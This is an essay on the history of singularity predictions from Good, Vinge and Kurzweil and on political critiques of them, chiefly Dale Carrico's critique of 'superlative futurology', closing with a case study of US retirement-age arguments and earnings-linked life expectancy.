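# Predictions of superintelligence as politics: the critique of singularitarian rhetoric and the replies to it

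## The singularity prediction and its first critics, 1965 to 2005

The technological singularity is a predicted point after which self-improving machine intelligence changes the world too fast, or too deeply, for anyone to foresee what follows. People who expect it and think humanity should prepare for it or bring it about safely are called Singularitarians. Many of them also expect it to bring very long lives and material abundance.

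Some critics think the singularity prediction is false. Others care less about whether it is true than about its effects while people wait for it. They argue that it directs money and attention, gives authority to the people who make it, and makes choices that are still open to argument look inevitable. Dale Carrico, a rhetorician who taught at Berkeley, developed the fullest version of this political criticism from 2004 on, but most of its parts were already in print by then. Both sides have often confused the question of whether the prediction is true with the question of what effects it has.

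Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary and older writers call it "strong" or human-level AI. Superintelligence means an artificial mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The singularity prediction is that superintelligence will follow soon after AGI, because machines will take over the work of designing machines.

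### The explosion argument

The standard form of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could in turn design better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

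In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set this argument out as premises, which makes its weak points easier to find. The premises are that there will be human-level AI; that if there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human; and that if there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, disinclination or active prevention.

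Good's reasoning supports the claim that each machine can build a better one, but it doesn't establish how much better, and an explosion requires gains that don't shrink too quickly. If the first redesign adds ten points of intelligence, the next five, and the next two and a half, intelligence keeps rising but the total gain never reaches twenty points. A related argument about speed, which Chalmers traces to Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky, does produce runaway growth in theory. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work their designers put in, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling then takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits would stop this process, though perhaps only at speeds far beyond any human mind.

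Good's paper already combined reasoning about machines with a case for building one. Its first sentence claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good proposed valuing the machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes", while noting that "the sign is uncertain". He doubted that funders would offer more than a thousandth of a Keynes. If the machine were worth a megakeynes, that spending would break even at a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Anyone who accepts such a large prize can defend the budget at almost any odds, and this pattern recurs throughout the later dispute.

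Good publicized the danger of the machine as well as its promise. In the report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He also acknowledged that talk would play a part, writing in 1965 that the machine would not reach the drawing board until "many people have talked big, and others have built small". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

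### Vinge and Kurzweil put dates on it

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, gave the event its familiar name. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, computer interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady growth of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also repeated the writer Charles Platt's jibe that AI enthusiasts had been promising this within thirty years for the last thirty years.

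Vinge used the word "singularity" for a point past which human forecasts would be no use. He argued that people solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds that ran such experiments much faster still would be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes and thought it might not be the worst. He also allowed that the singularity might never happen. In that case, he wrote, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s because nobody had managed to automate the design work, and no machine would ever wake up.

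Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government in the world feared it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. This is a claim about politics, and no evidence about computers supports it. The record of arms control is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and secretly broke it, as Vinge would expect, but the 1963 treaty that ended American and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere held. Vinge spent about a paragraph on the question. Later in the essay he softened his answer, comparing humanity to people who set off an avalanche and may still choose where to nudge it.

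Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for a machine that read print aloud to blind people, argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that technological progress accelerates. He began with evolution, which he said speeds up because each stage produces more capable methods that are used to make the next. He saw technology as a continuation of biological evolution by other means. As a technology gets cheaper and more powerful, he argued, people put more resources into it, which adds a second layer of growth. When a method such as shrinking transistors reaches its limits, a new one takes over.

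Kurzweil's best evidence concerned computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that the doubling time fell from three years before 1950 to two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and to about one year by 2001. He estimated that the rate of technological progress in general doubles every decade. At that rate, a century would bring roughly 15,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Kurzweil, who held that the acceleration is itself accelerating, put the figure at 20,000.

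The data on computing are solid. The data on progress in general are much weaker, because they depend on what the historian counts as a unit of progress, and that has no standard measure. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objected that the reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally, with twenty years' worth of progress in fourteen years, the same again in seven, and so on. Those intervals add up to 28 years, so progress counted from 2000 would become infinite in 2028. The objection is fair to that wording but less so to the underlying rule, since a quantity that doubles every decade never becomes infinite. Kurzweil said that growth would stay finite and would only look like a rupture to unassisted human minds.

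In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that machines would have both the hardware and the software of human intelligence by 2029. He set the singularity at 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. Blood-cell-sized robots would reverse ageing, and molecular-scale manufacturing would make "virtually any physical product" from cheap materials. He expected such advances to overcome disease, pollution and poverty. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, found no clear reason in its review, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, why the singularity should come at a billionfold, since Kurzweil's predictions for the early 2030s already look disruptive enough. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept the same dates, as PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll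 expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reported, and mainly added the recent successes of machine learning as evidence.

### A movement to receive the prediction

Kurzweil's book found a ready audience among transhumanists, who favour using technology to surpass human biological limits. Transhumanism owes its name largely to a 1957 essay by the biologist Julian Huxley. Its modern form owes more to the Extropians, a mostly Californian circle around the philosopher Max More, who co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. The title is a word coined as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. More's published principles, which he revised through the 1990s, called for boundless expansion and self-transformation, and also for "spontaneous order", a phrase that free-market thinkers associate with the economist Friedrich Hayek. The principles therefore combined the hope of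 outliving the body with a distrust of government planning.

The group's mailing list discussed freezing the dead for later revival, copying minds into computers, and the singularity. By November 2000 one member, Fehlinger (2000), could refer in *A harrumph at the Singularity* to "Singularitarian thinking (as it is known around here)" and expect the others to understand. The post announced a hostile essay by Jaron Lanier. Earlier critics had approached the same ideas from politics, history and literature.

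### The first critics

In *The Californian Ideology*, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron (1995), media theorists at the University of Westminster in London, examined how the technology culture of the American West Coast had combined the hippies' dislike of authority with the entrepreneur's love of markets. They attributed the combination to technological determinism, the belief that machines drive social change by a logic of their own. Radicals could expect the network to become an electronic agora, where everyone speaks freely, while conservatives could expect an electronic marketplace. Neither had to fight the other, because both expected the technology to settle the matter. The essay was not about the singularity. Barbrook has described how it drew on Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology* in an interview with the media scholar Schneider (2023), *Polemic Becomes Canon*.

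Barbrook and Cameron noted that public money, much of it military, had paid for the early computers and for the network that became the internet, so the legendary lone entrepreneur was relying on work that taxpayers had funded. They also pointed out that Thomas Jefferson, a hero of the Californian ideologues, wrote about liberty while owning slaves. They warned that a digital economy open only to some could reproduce the plantation in high-tech form, and they treated the wish to become "post-human" as an outgrowth of the privileges of a well-paid technical class. According to the publisher's summary of *The Internet Revolution*, which reissued their text, Silicon Valley's boosters called them "looney lefties".

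Their history undermines the idea that technology advances by itself, though it does not show that any particular forecast is wrong. If governments shaped computing from the 1940s to the 1970s by choosing what to fund, then someone like Vinge has to explain why they no longer can.

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian of technology David Noble argued that Western engineering had grown up inside a Christian project to recover the divine likeness that Adam lost in the Fall. He traced this project from the ninth century, when the theologian John Scotus Eriugena gave the mechanical arts a place in human redemption, through medieval monks and Francis Bacon to nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence. He saw an old contempt for the body in AI. Descartes had treated the mind as the godlike part of a person, and Noble thought researchers who hoped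 to move minds into machines wanted to free that part from mortal flesh. He objected that people in pursuit of transcendence neglect what mortals need, and that societies that share their enchantment continue to suffer for it.

A genealogy of this sort explains why people want something but has little bearing on whether they will get it. Noble himself documented the religious feeling that ran through the American space programme, and the programme put men on the moon. This does not refute his argument about priorities, since one can still ask what else the money could have bought.

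N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar trained in chemistry, attacked the premise that a person could be moved into a computer. *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) opens with a scene from the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), in which a robot surgeon takes a brain apart layer by layer and reads each layer into a computer, transferring the person to it. Hayles asked how anyone had come to find this plausible. Her answer starts with Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs engineer who in 1948 defined the quantity of information in a message by its probability alone. A message of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit whether it decides a football kick-off or an execution. Shannon left meaning out on purpose, because he was designing communication systems and wanted a measure that stayed stable from one context to the next. At the Macy conferences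 on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, the British physicist Donald MacKay offered a rival definition that tied information to the change it makes in whoever receives it, but this was harder to measure and Shannon's definition prevailed.

Hayles argued that an engineer's simplification then became a picture of the world in which reality consists of patterns and bodies merely hold them. That picture makes it easy to think that a mind could leave its body and lose nothing. She wanted a version of the "posthuman" that keeps mortality and the body in view, without rejecting machines or the word itself.

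Her argument is strong against superlongevity, the promise of indefinite life, where that promise depends on copying people into computers. It has much less force against the intelligence explosion, because a machine can outdo engineers at engineering without containing anybody's self. Good had also considered the role of the body. Much of his 1965 paper concerns how a brain physically embodies meaning, and he thought a machine would learn more easily if it were "somewhat of a robot".

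Lanier (2000) combined several of these ideas in *One Half a Manifesto*. He was a pioneer of virtual reality, and the people he was criticising were his friends. He gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to six linked beliefs. The first five are that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality; that people are nothing more than such patterns; that subjective experience is an illusion or a side effect; that something like Darwinian selection explains all creativity and culture; and that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, will improve the quality of software as well as the quantity of computing. The sixth is that biology and physics will merge with computer science, and that at some moment, perhaps around 2020, being human in the old sense will become impossible or unrecognisable.

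He objected that computers cannot start designing their successors until somebody writes the software to get them started, and he saw no evidence that people could write it. Enthusiasts therefore relied on evolution to produce it. He also argued that real computers, unlike theoretical ones, break for reasons nobody can fully trace, and that their successors are stuck with old design decisions. This part of the essay has aged badly, because engineers now train capable systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour by hand, much as Good had expected.

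Lanier's essay also makes an argument that does not depend on the forecast. Turing had proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Lanier pointed out that the judge might instead have become less intelligent, and he thought this was happening every day. Americans borrowed money they did not need to improve their ratings from simple credit-scoring programs, and office workers put up with word processors that wrongly guessed what they meant to type. He argued that people tolerated bad software because they believed machines were intelligent, and concluded that AI is better understood as "a belief system instead of a technology". The credit-score example is a good one because it shows how a belief about machines can change what people do whether or not the belief is true.

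Lanier closed by comparing this "cybernetic eschatology" to Marxism. He thought both held "a doctrine of historical predestination", the idea that the course of history is already settled. He later told the journalist David Kushner, for *When Humans & Machines Merge*, that the singularity was a new religion, "and a particularly kooky one at that".

The Extropians' reactions varied. One list member, Fabulich (2000), thought the essay "a fantastically good piece of work". In *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"*, an editor at the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, reduced the essay to a claim that Lanier was virtuous and everyone else deluded.

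### How Kurzweil answered

Kurzweil replied to Lanier within a year, in *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001), and at greater length in 2005. In the first reply he accepted that subjective experience is real and cannot be measured, but rejected the label of totalist. As evidence that software was improving, he noted that a speech-recognition program with a vocabulary of a thousand words cost $5,000 in 1985, while one with a hundred thousand words cost $50 in 2001. He reckoned that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, which was slower than hardware but still exponential. Lanier had asked whether he chose data points to fit his curves, and he answered that more points only made the trend clearer. This is right about calculating machines but does not resolve the doubt about his broader curve of all technical progress. To create the software that intelligent machines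 still lacked, he proposed scanning the brain in ever finer detail, working out its methods region by region, and copying them, which he expected to take about thirty years.

Kurzweil widened the reply in the ninth chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, much of which the AI commentator Alan D. Thompson reproduces in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*. The chapter lists thirteen criticisms, eleven of which concern whether machines could do, or be, what he predicts. To the objection that exponential growth always hits a limit, he replies that there is a limit but it is very far off. He estimates that a one-kilogram computer built to the best design that physics permits could have some ten thousand trillion times the computing power of all living brains. To the objection that nobody can predict the future, he replies that single projects are unpredictable but the overall trend is not. He compares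 this to a gas, where nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole with great accuracy.

That analogy deserves more suspicion than he gave it. The gas laws work because vast numbers of molecules move more or less independently, so their individual variations cancel out. Chip manufacturing and AI research depend on a fairly small number of firms and funders that watch and copy each other, and a single law or bankruptcy can change the overall result. The comparison also makes human decisions look like noise, an objection Barbrook, Cameron and Lanier had already raised.

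Kurzweil answers the two political criticisms on the list briefly. Lanier and others had called it terrifying that the rich might buy enhancements no one else could afford. Kurzweil replies that information technologies start out expensive and bad and end up excellent and nearly free, and that the lag, then about ten years, would shrink to two or three within two decades. This fits mobile phones, one of his examples, but not AIDS drugs, the other. The price of AIDS drugs in poor countries did fall from tens of thousands of dollars a year per patient to around a hundred, but largely through politics, as Indian manufacturers sold generic copies and campaigners fought the patent holders and their governments. In the same passage, Kurzweil blames the rich nations for sharing the drugs too slowly.

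The other political objection came from Leon Fuerth, who had been national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore. He told a conference of futurists in 2002 that most Americans would not sit still while an elite uploaded itself into a "cyberspace paradise", and that there would be vehement debate. Kurzweil answered that regulation had never measurably slowed the trends, that progress flowed around controversies such as the one over stem cells like a stream around stones, and that there would be no such elite anyway. He also predicted that people with enhanced intelligence would win the debate because they "will be far better debaters". That was partly a joke, but it did not address Fuerth's point that the public has a right to decide.

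### Four charges

By 2005, critics had made four different accusations, often together, and answering one does not answer the others.

One charge is that the prediction is unfounded. Lanier's point about software and the doubts about Kurzweil's dates are both forms of this charge. Evidence about machines can settle it, and more of that evidence will come as the predicted dates pass.

Noble and Lanier called the prediction religion in disguise. That is a claim about how people hold it, and a useful test is whether believers change their minds. Yudkowsky once wrote an essay expecting the singularity by 2021, but he later marked it obsolete and dropped its argument from hardware trends. Prophets don't usually revise their views this way. Kurzweil has never changed his two dates, though neither has arrived yet.

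Barbrook and Cameron charge that the prediction serves particular interests. That charge needs evidence about who gains money or standing when others believe the prediction. Good's megakeynes shows how the person asking can gain in this way even when sincere.

Fuerth objected that such talk closes off democratic choice, and Lanier's remark about predestination makes much the same point. This charge is the hardest to judge on its own, because it depends on whether the singularity is in fact inevitable. If Vinge was right that no government could stop the process, then he closed off no real choice. If he was wrong, then persuading people of it may help to make it true, as officials give up on rules they believe to be futile. Chalmers avoids the charge because he counts deliberate prevention among the things that could stop superintelligence from arriving, so one can accept his view of the intelligence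 explosion and still think that people have a choice.

A prediction can be true even when the person making it stands to gain from it, and Moore's law is the obvious example. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel, forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Few people stood to gain more if customers and investors believed him. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and its Pentium 4, in 2000, had 42 million, a doubling every two years and a few weeks. This may be partly because chip makers adopted the forecast as a target. An IBM research head whom Kurzweil quotes called the law "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil thought the trend had a deeper cause, but Moore's forecast was right under either explanation.

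## Carrico's critique of superlative futurology, 2004 to 2013

Chip makers planned openly to meet Moore's forecast, but Dale Carrico argued that a goal can also steer people who would deny having it. In his account, the goals of superintelligence, vastly extended life and complete abundance shape how economists, advertisers and officials talk about technology, although few of them would admit to expecting any of these. He called talk that inflates ordinary technical aims into such goals "superlative futurology", or "superlativity" for short.

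Carrico had close ties to the people he criticised. From 2004 to 2008 he was a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a prominent transhumanist, had co-founded. In *A Non-Superlative Disagreement on Human Finitude*, the transhumanist Cannon (2008) called Carrico better acquainted with the ideology than any other opponent he knew of. Carrico took a doctorate in rhetoric at Berkeley in 2005 under the philosopher Judith Butler, and he named his blog Amor Mundi ("love of the world") after the personal motto of the political theorist Hannah Arendt.

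### Ideals that guide without being reached

The idea of a regulative ideal comes from Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he distinguished using an idea constitutively, as a description of a real object that people could come to know, from using it regulatively, as a rule for inquiry. One of his examples is the idea of the world as a complete whole. Nobody can follow the chain of causes back to its end, so a philosopher who claims to know whether it had a beginning has misused the idea. But the idea is still useful as a rule to look for the cause of every cause one finds. Kant compared such ideas to the point behind a mirror where lines of sight seem to meet. Nothing is there, but the illusion helps as long as nobody goes looking for the object.

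Later writers use "regulative ideal" more loosely, for any unreachable goal that still guides how people think and act. Carrico used it this way in 2007, in a reply to the transhumanist Giulio Prisco that the IEET published. He wrote that superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance are the regulative ideals driving mainstream talk about technology and development, and also the literal beliefs of a few marginal groups. In Kant's terms, these groups use the ideas constitutively rather than regulatively.

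Carrico departs from Kant in two ways. Kant's inquirers can state the rule they follow, but Carrico thought mainstream speakers would reject the three goals as crazy if anyone stated them plainly. Kant also thought regulative ideas were indispensable to science, while Carrico thought these three did damage. He did not object to guiding ideals in general. In Amor Mundi's *"Technological Immortalism" As Superlativity Discourse* (2007), he described in neutral terms a regulative ideal for medicine, under which everyone on earth would have the health of the healthiest people now alive and the century or so of life that only the luckiest get. He thought that even this "conservative" goal would unsettle people's understanding of pregnancy, illness, ageing and death. Unlike superlongevity, it is aimed at people who lack what others already have.

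### The schema

In October 2007, Carrico set out the structure of the argument in *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, matching each "super" goal with an attribute of God above it and an ordinary public good below it. The last column here adds policies he proposed or defended in other posts that autumn.

| Attribute of God | Superlative goal | Worldly counterpart | Policies he favoured |
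|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Warranted knowledge | Lifelong education, shorter copyright terms, open research, independent media |
| Omnipotence | Superlongevity (later "supercapacitation") | Consensual healthcare | Universal basic care, sanitation, treatment of neglected diseases |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Commonwealth | Labour and welfare standards, progressive taxes on income and property |

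Warranted knowledge means beliefs that people have good reason to hold after open inquiry. Consensual healthcare means treatment that people choose freely and with proper information. Commonwealth means prosperity that people build together through public investment and private enterprise. The revised text of Amor Mundi's *A Superlative Schema* (2007) replaces superlongevity with "supercapacitation", which covers every kind of enhanced power and often amounts to long life. The new term fits the schema better because living for ever would not necessarily make a being powerful.

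The third row, on superabundance, needs the most explanation. Theologians who believe in a perfectly good and all-powerful God have to explain why evil persists, and Carrico saw a version of this difficulty behind superabundance. People want incompatible things and have to bargain over them. Superabundance is supposed to remove the need to bargain by using technology to provide enough of everything.

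Carrico argued that each "super" term takes its meaning from a worldly good and its emotional force from a divine attribute. Superlongevity, for example, would consist of medical treatments for clearer arteries, fewer tumours and slower loss of cells. He thought the word excites people more than a pill for blood pressure does because it revives an old hope of escaping death. People who use the term play down both its medical meaning and its religious appeal, so it sounds grander than medicine and more scientific than religion.

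He tested this on an argument by Anne Corwin, a blogger who supported longevity research. Corwin had pointed out that treating high blood pressure already lengthens lives, so longevity medicine exists and almost everyone approves of it. She asked why the same approval should not extend to treatments for the damage that comes with age. Carrico accepted the premise but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that doctors who treat high blood pressure should not describe their work as part of "defeating aging". Advocates of rejuvenation research should instead describe their own work as healthcare, including the repair of the seven kinds of bodily damage targeted by SENS, the best-known programme. Research on ageing would then compete for money with clean water and basic clinics on the same terms.

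Corwin mostly agreed, but she asked whether it was superlative merely to imagine that doctors might one day make death from ageing rare, or whether one also had to promise that it would happen soon and by a particular route. Carrico's schema does not settle this. If he objects only to such promises, a careful forecaster who offers conditions and probabilities escapes the criticism, as Chalmers largely does with his "absent defeaters". If he objects even to imagining the outcome, he needs an argument from biology, and there is none in the schema. Most of what he wrote suggests that he objected to the promises, since he repeatedly said that his priorities were compatible with funding useful research.

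### Can an incoherent goal guide anyone?

In an essay from a few years earlier, *Transformation Not Transcendence*, Carrico had noted that theologians never reconciled the attributes of God. A God who knows everything in advance seems to have no power to do otherwise, and a God who knows about horrors and could prevent them does not look perfectly good. He admitted in the schema that this raised a difficulty for his own argument, because it was unclear how such ideas could work as regulative ideals. He left the question open ("so who knows?") after noting that philosophers treat the correspondence of words to the world as a regulative ideal of truth, an idea he also considered empty.

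Carrico's partial answer was that people turn the impossible idea into one they can picture, as a child imagines God as an old man with a long beard. Omniscience becomes superintelligence, which sounds like something an engineer could work on.

A better answer to his doubt than the one he gave is that a goal can be incoherent as a destination and still tell people which way to go. There is no largest whole number, but someone told to get as close to it as possible will know to choose twelve over seven. Such goals can fail to guide people when they conflict, because a step toward one may be a step away from another. Superintelligence, longevity and abundance do not obviously conflict, so there is no logical reason they can't guide people.

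Taming omniscience into superintelligence creates a different problem, because superintelligence, unlike omniscience, is a coherent idea that people might realise. If they can, a company that aims at it has an ordinary goal. Carrico's Kantian description therefore depends on the assumption that nobody will achieve it. He defended that assumption in 2013 by writing that Moore's law was no more likely to produce superintelligence soon than a growing pile of sand or abacuses. The comparison looks much weaker now, because larger models trained with more computing power did become much more capable. His complaints about how talk of superintelligence affects politics may still hold, but they can't rely on the claim that the goal is a fantasy.

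### Five charges

In the reply to Prisco, Carrico summarised the critique as five charges against superlative talk:

1. It is unrealistic and sensational in ways that disrupt public discussion of science and technology when the public urgently needs it.
2. It inflames the irrational fears and fantasies about human power that any talk of technology tends to stir up.
3. It encourages groups built on faith and shared identity, which he thought harmful to their members and dangerous to democracy.
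4. It spreads elitist, alarmist, escapist and reductive attitudes that suit those who already hold power, whatever politics its advocates profess.
5. In its extremity it exposes the irrationality and authoritarianism of mainstream talk about "global development" and "technoscientific progress".

Only the charge of unrealism concerns whether the predictions are true, and even there Carrico objects to their effect on discussion. His charge about power resembles Barbrook and Cameron's but does not require anyone to be insincere. P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, which reprints a later summary of his views, explains that companies and officials can present themselves as the only people who understand "accelerating" change and use this as a reason to leave the public out. Talk of risks to human existence can also push decisions toward armies and very large engineering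 projects. Both claims could be checked against evidence, such as which agencies gained authority after such arguments and which hearings never took place, but Carrico asserted the pattern more often than he documented it.

In *Prologue for Futural Politics*, quoted in P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism*, Carrico also argued that identity politics can protect a stigmatised minority but is a poor way to decide about technology. Such decisions need to stay open to everyone they affect, and a group that identifies with one outcome has already chosen it. Its members will tend to take objections to that outcome as attacks on themselves.

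On the same page, Carrico made an argument that applies even if the predictions come true. He was certain that if radical longevity medicine or machine intelligence did eventually arrive, its politics would consist of many small fights over funding, testing, safety and access, among the people with a stake in each. He argued that futurologists who debate years in advance which future is likeliest would not have clarified any of those fights.

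Carrico's argument depends on change arriving in steps. That is a fair assumption for medicine, where drugs come one at a time and regulators review each. In the intelligence explosion that Good and Vinge described, the steps would come too fast for anyone to fight over them, so people who expect it have a reason to prepare early. Carrico offered his argument as independent of the forecast, but it rests on his own forecast about the speed of change.

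### Technologies, progress and "The Future"

Carrico (2013) gave the most systematic version of the critique in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, published in the journal *Existenz*. He drew seven distinctions and thought futurology would be untenable if people kept all of them in mind at once. Most of his argument depends on four of them.

Carrico began by distinguishing actual technologies from "technology" as a single thing. He argued that at any moment some technologies are improving, some have stalled and others are being discarded, so it makes no sense to be for or against all of them, or to say that they are accelerating as a whole. He drew on the French critic Roland Barthes, who in *Mythologies* (1957) described myth as "depoliticized speech". Barthes's best-known example is a magazine cover showing a young Black soldier saluting the French flag. The picture makes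 the French empire look like a plain fact without arguing for it. Carrico thought the word "technology" has the same effect on things that particular people funded, built and could have built differently.

The argument counts against Kurzweil's curve of general progress, which had no standard unit, but it is weaker against averages. There is no single thing called "the weather" either, but the planet has an average temperature, and it can rise. An average misleads when people forget how the values behind it are spread out.

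Carrico next paired progress with destiny. All progress is progress toward some end, he argued, and people disagree about ends. He quoted C. S. Lewis's remark in *The Abolition of Man* that what we call man's power over nature is power that some people hold and may withhold from others. The word "enhancement" hides such disagreements by sounding neutral. Training can make a child better at compulsory exams but less critical and sociable, and whether this is an improvement depends on what one wants for the child. Claims of inevitability also hide disagreement, by making everyone's preferences seem irrelevant. Carrico listed supposedly inevitable promises that had failed, including nuclear power too cheap to meter, the paperless office, and the shared leisure that automation would bring.

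He then compared mainstream futurology with the superlative kind. Mainstream futurology, found in World Bank reports, think-tank papers, company presentations and TED talks, looks for "trends" and offers scenarios, which he considered thin science fiction without plot or characters. A trend, in his view, is a story that people put together afterwards and then mistake for a force. Superlative futurology, he argued, takes the same material further, turning concerns about network security and usable software into predictions of the singularity, access to medical care into predictions of immortality, and the administration of welfare into predictions of machines that make everything for free.

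His own practice was less strict than this. In Amor Mundi's *The Technodevelopmental Quartet* (2007) he objected to the vocabulary of trends, then named four developments that he expected to shape politics for the rest of his life: dwindling resources, peer-to-peer networks, new medical techniques and the spread of weapons. He preferred to call them "openings" for struggle, which leaves more room for choice, but they were still predictions. Under dwindling resources he included "Peak Oil", the expected decline of oil production, and this prediction was wrong, as production has since reached new records.

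Carrico also criticised opponents of human enhancement. He argued that writers who want to ban new treatments to protect human nature usually believe the enthusiasts' claims, but fear the outcome the enthusiasts want. In his view, both camps let a self-appointed few decide what a proper human being is, by defining either an optimal body or a natural one.

Carrico's contrast between "The Future" and futurity draws most on Arendt. "The Future" is the destination that one group projects from its own hopes and fears. Futurity is the openness of the present, which exists because many people who want different things share the world and nobody can foresee what they will do together. Carrico modelled futurity on what Arendt called natality, the idea that each birth brings someone new into the world and each political act repeats that beginning, with consequences nobody can know beforehand.

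Carrico also took from Arendt an account of who should judge technical change. In a 1963 essay on the conquest of space, she asked whether reaching the moon adds to human stature. She held that this was not a scientific question, so scientists could answer it only as citizens, in everyday language. Carrico concluded that experts have to make technical changes intelligible to the people they affect, even when this is hard and slows things down. This strengthens Leon Fuerth's objection to Kurzweil, because it gives a reason why a better-informed elite should not simply win the debate.

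Carrico took Arendt's ideas furthest on the subject of violence. She held that power arises when people act together, and that violence, which works through instruments, can destroy power but not create it. Carrico inferred that closing off futurity is a kind of violence, since it treats citizens as parts of a predictable mechanism. That is a stretch, because a reader of Kurzweil remains free to disagree, vote and organise. A forecast can persuade people that organising is pointless, which is serious but not violence.

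An anonymous commenter on the schema made the main objection to futurity, which is that choices in the present depend on models of the future. The commenter gave the example of preventing deaths at age five or at age fifty. As an illustration, if saving the child gains 75 years of life and saving the adult gains 30, the child counts for two and a half times as much. A one in ten chance that medicine will let today's children live another thousand years, but will come too late for the adult, raises the child's expected gain to about 168 years, more than five times the adult's. A one in a hundred chance raises it only to about 84 years, which hardly changes the original comparison.

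Carrico answered that he did not object to foresight or models, provided they grew out of present struggles and reflected the views of many people rather than one group. This is sensible advice about who should build the model, but it does not help a health minister decide what to do when the model contains a small chance of an enormous gain. Good's megakeynes raise the same problem, and the best way to deal with it is to examine the probability.

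### The senators and the retirement age

In one checkable example from the 2013 essay, Carrico wrote that life expectancy at retirement age, for people who work for a living, was not rising remotely as fast as US senators "quoting futurologists" said. The senators were using their claim to justify raising the eligibility ages for Social Security, the public pension, and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people.

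A 1983 reform was already raising the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, and longer lives were prompting calls to raise it again (Economic Policy Institute, 2008). The most prominent advocate was Alan Simpson, a former senator from Wyoming who co-chaired a presidential commission on the deficit in 2010. Common Dreams (2011) reported his argument that the founders of Social Security chose 65 because life expectancy was then 63. That figure is life expectancy at birth, and the many deaths in childhood lowered it. According to the Manhattan Institute, men who had reached 65 by 1940 lived another 11.9 years on average.

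A better case for raising the retirement age uses life expectancy at 65. The Dish's *Raising The Retirement Age* (2011) cited official figures showing that it had grown by more than five years since 1940, while the pension age had risen by one. Klieber (2009) reproduces cohort figures from the Social Security trustees, which show that a man of 65 could expect to live 12.7 more years in 1940 and 17.5 in 2007. If people draw pensions for nearly five years longer, asking them to start a little later does not sound harsh.

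These averages combine groups with very different prospects. Hilary Waldron's *Trends in Mortality Differentials and Life Expectancy for Male Social Security-Covered Workers* (2007), a study for the Social Security Administration, followed a one per cent sample of the agency's records. It ranked men by average earnings between ages 45 and 55, split them into a top and a bottom half, and compared deaths from age 60 on. The table gives men's remaining life expectancy at 65. The last column, calculated from Waldron's survival figures, shows how many years of full pension men born in 1941 could expect if it started at 67, allowing for those who die before then.

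| Men by earnings | Born 1912 | Born 1941 | Gain | Born 1941, pension from 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 15.5 | 21.5 | 6.0 | about 19.5 |
| Bottom half | 14.8 | 16.1 | 1.3 | about 14 |

Under the later pension age, better-paid men still get about four more years than better-paid men born in 1912 could expect from 65. Lower-paid men get slightly fewer than their 1912 counterparts, so a rule that looks like a way to share the benefits of longer life takes back more than the whole gain from the half who gained least. Americans can claim a reduced pension from 62, so a higher full-pension age mostly means smaller monthly payments, but the loss is uneven in the same way.

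Waldron cautioned that the study covered only men and left out those with no earnings between 45 and 55, about one in six, who tend to be in worse health. Almost all the results for men born in 1941 are projections, because these men were only 60 when the data ended, and the projections assume that the trends of the previous thirty years would continue for another thirty. A widening gap may also contain some good news, if frail low earners who would once have died before 60 were now surviving to be counted.

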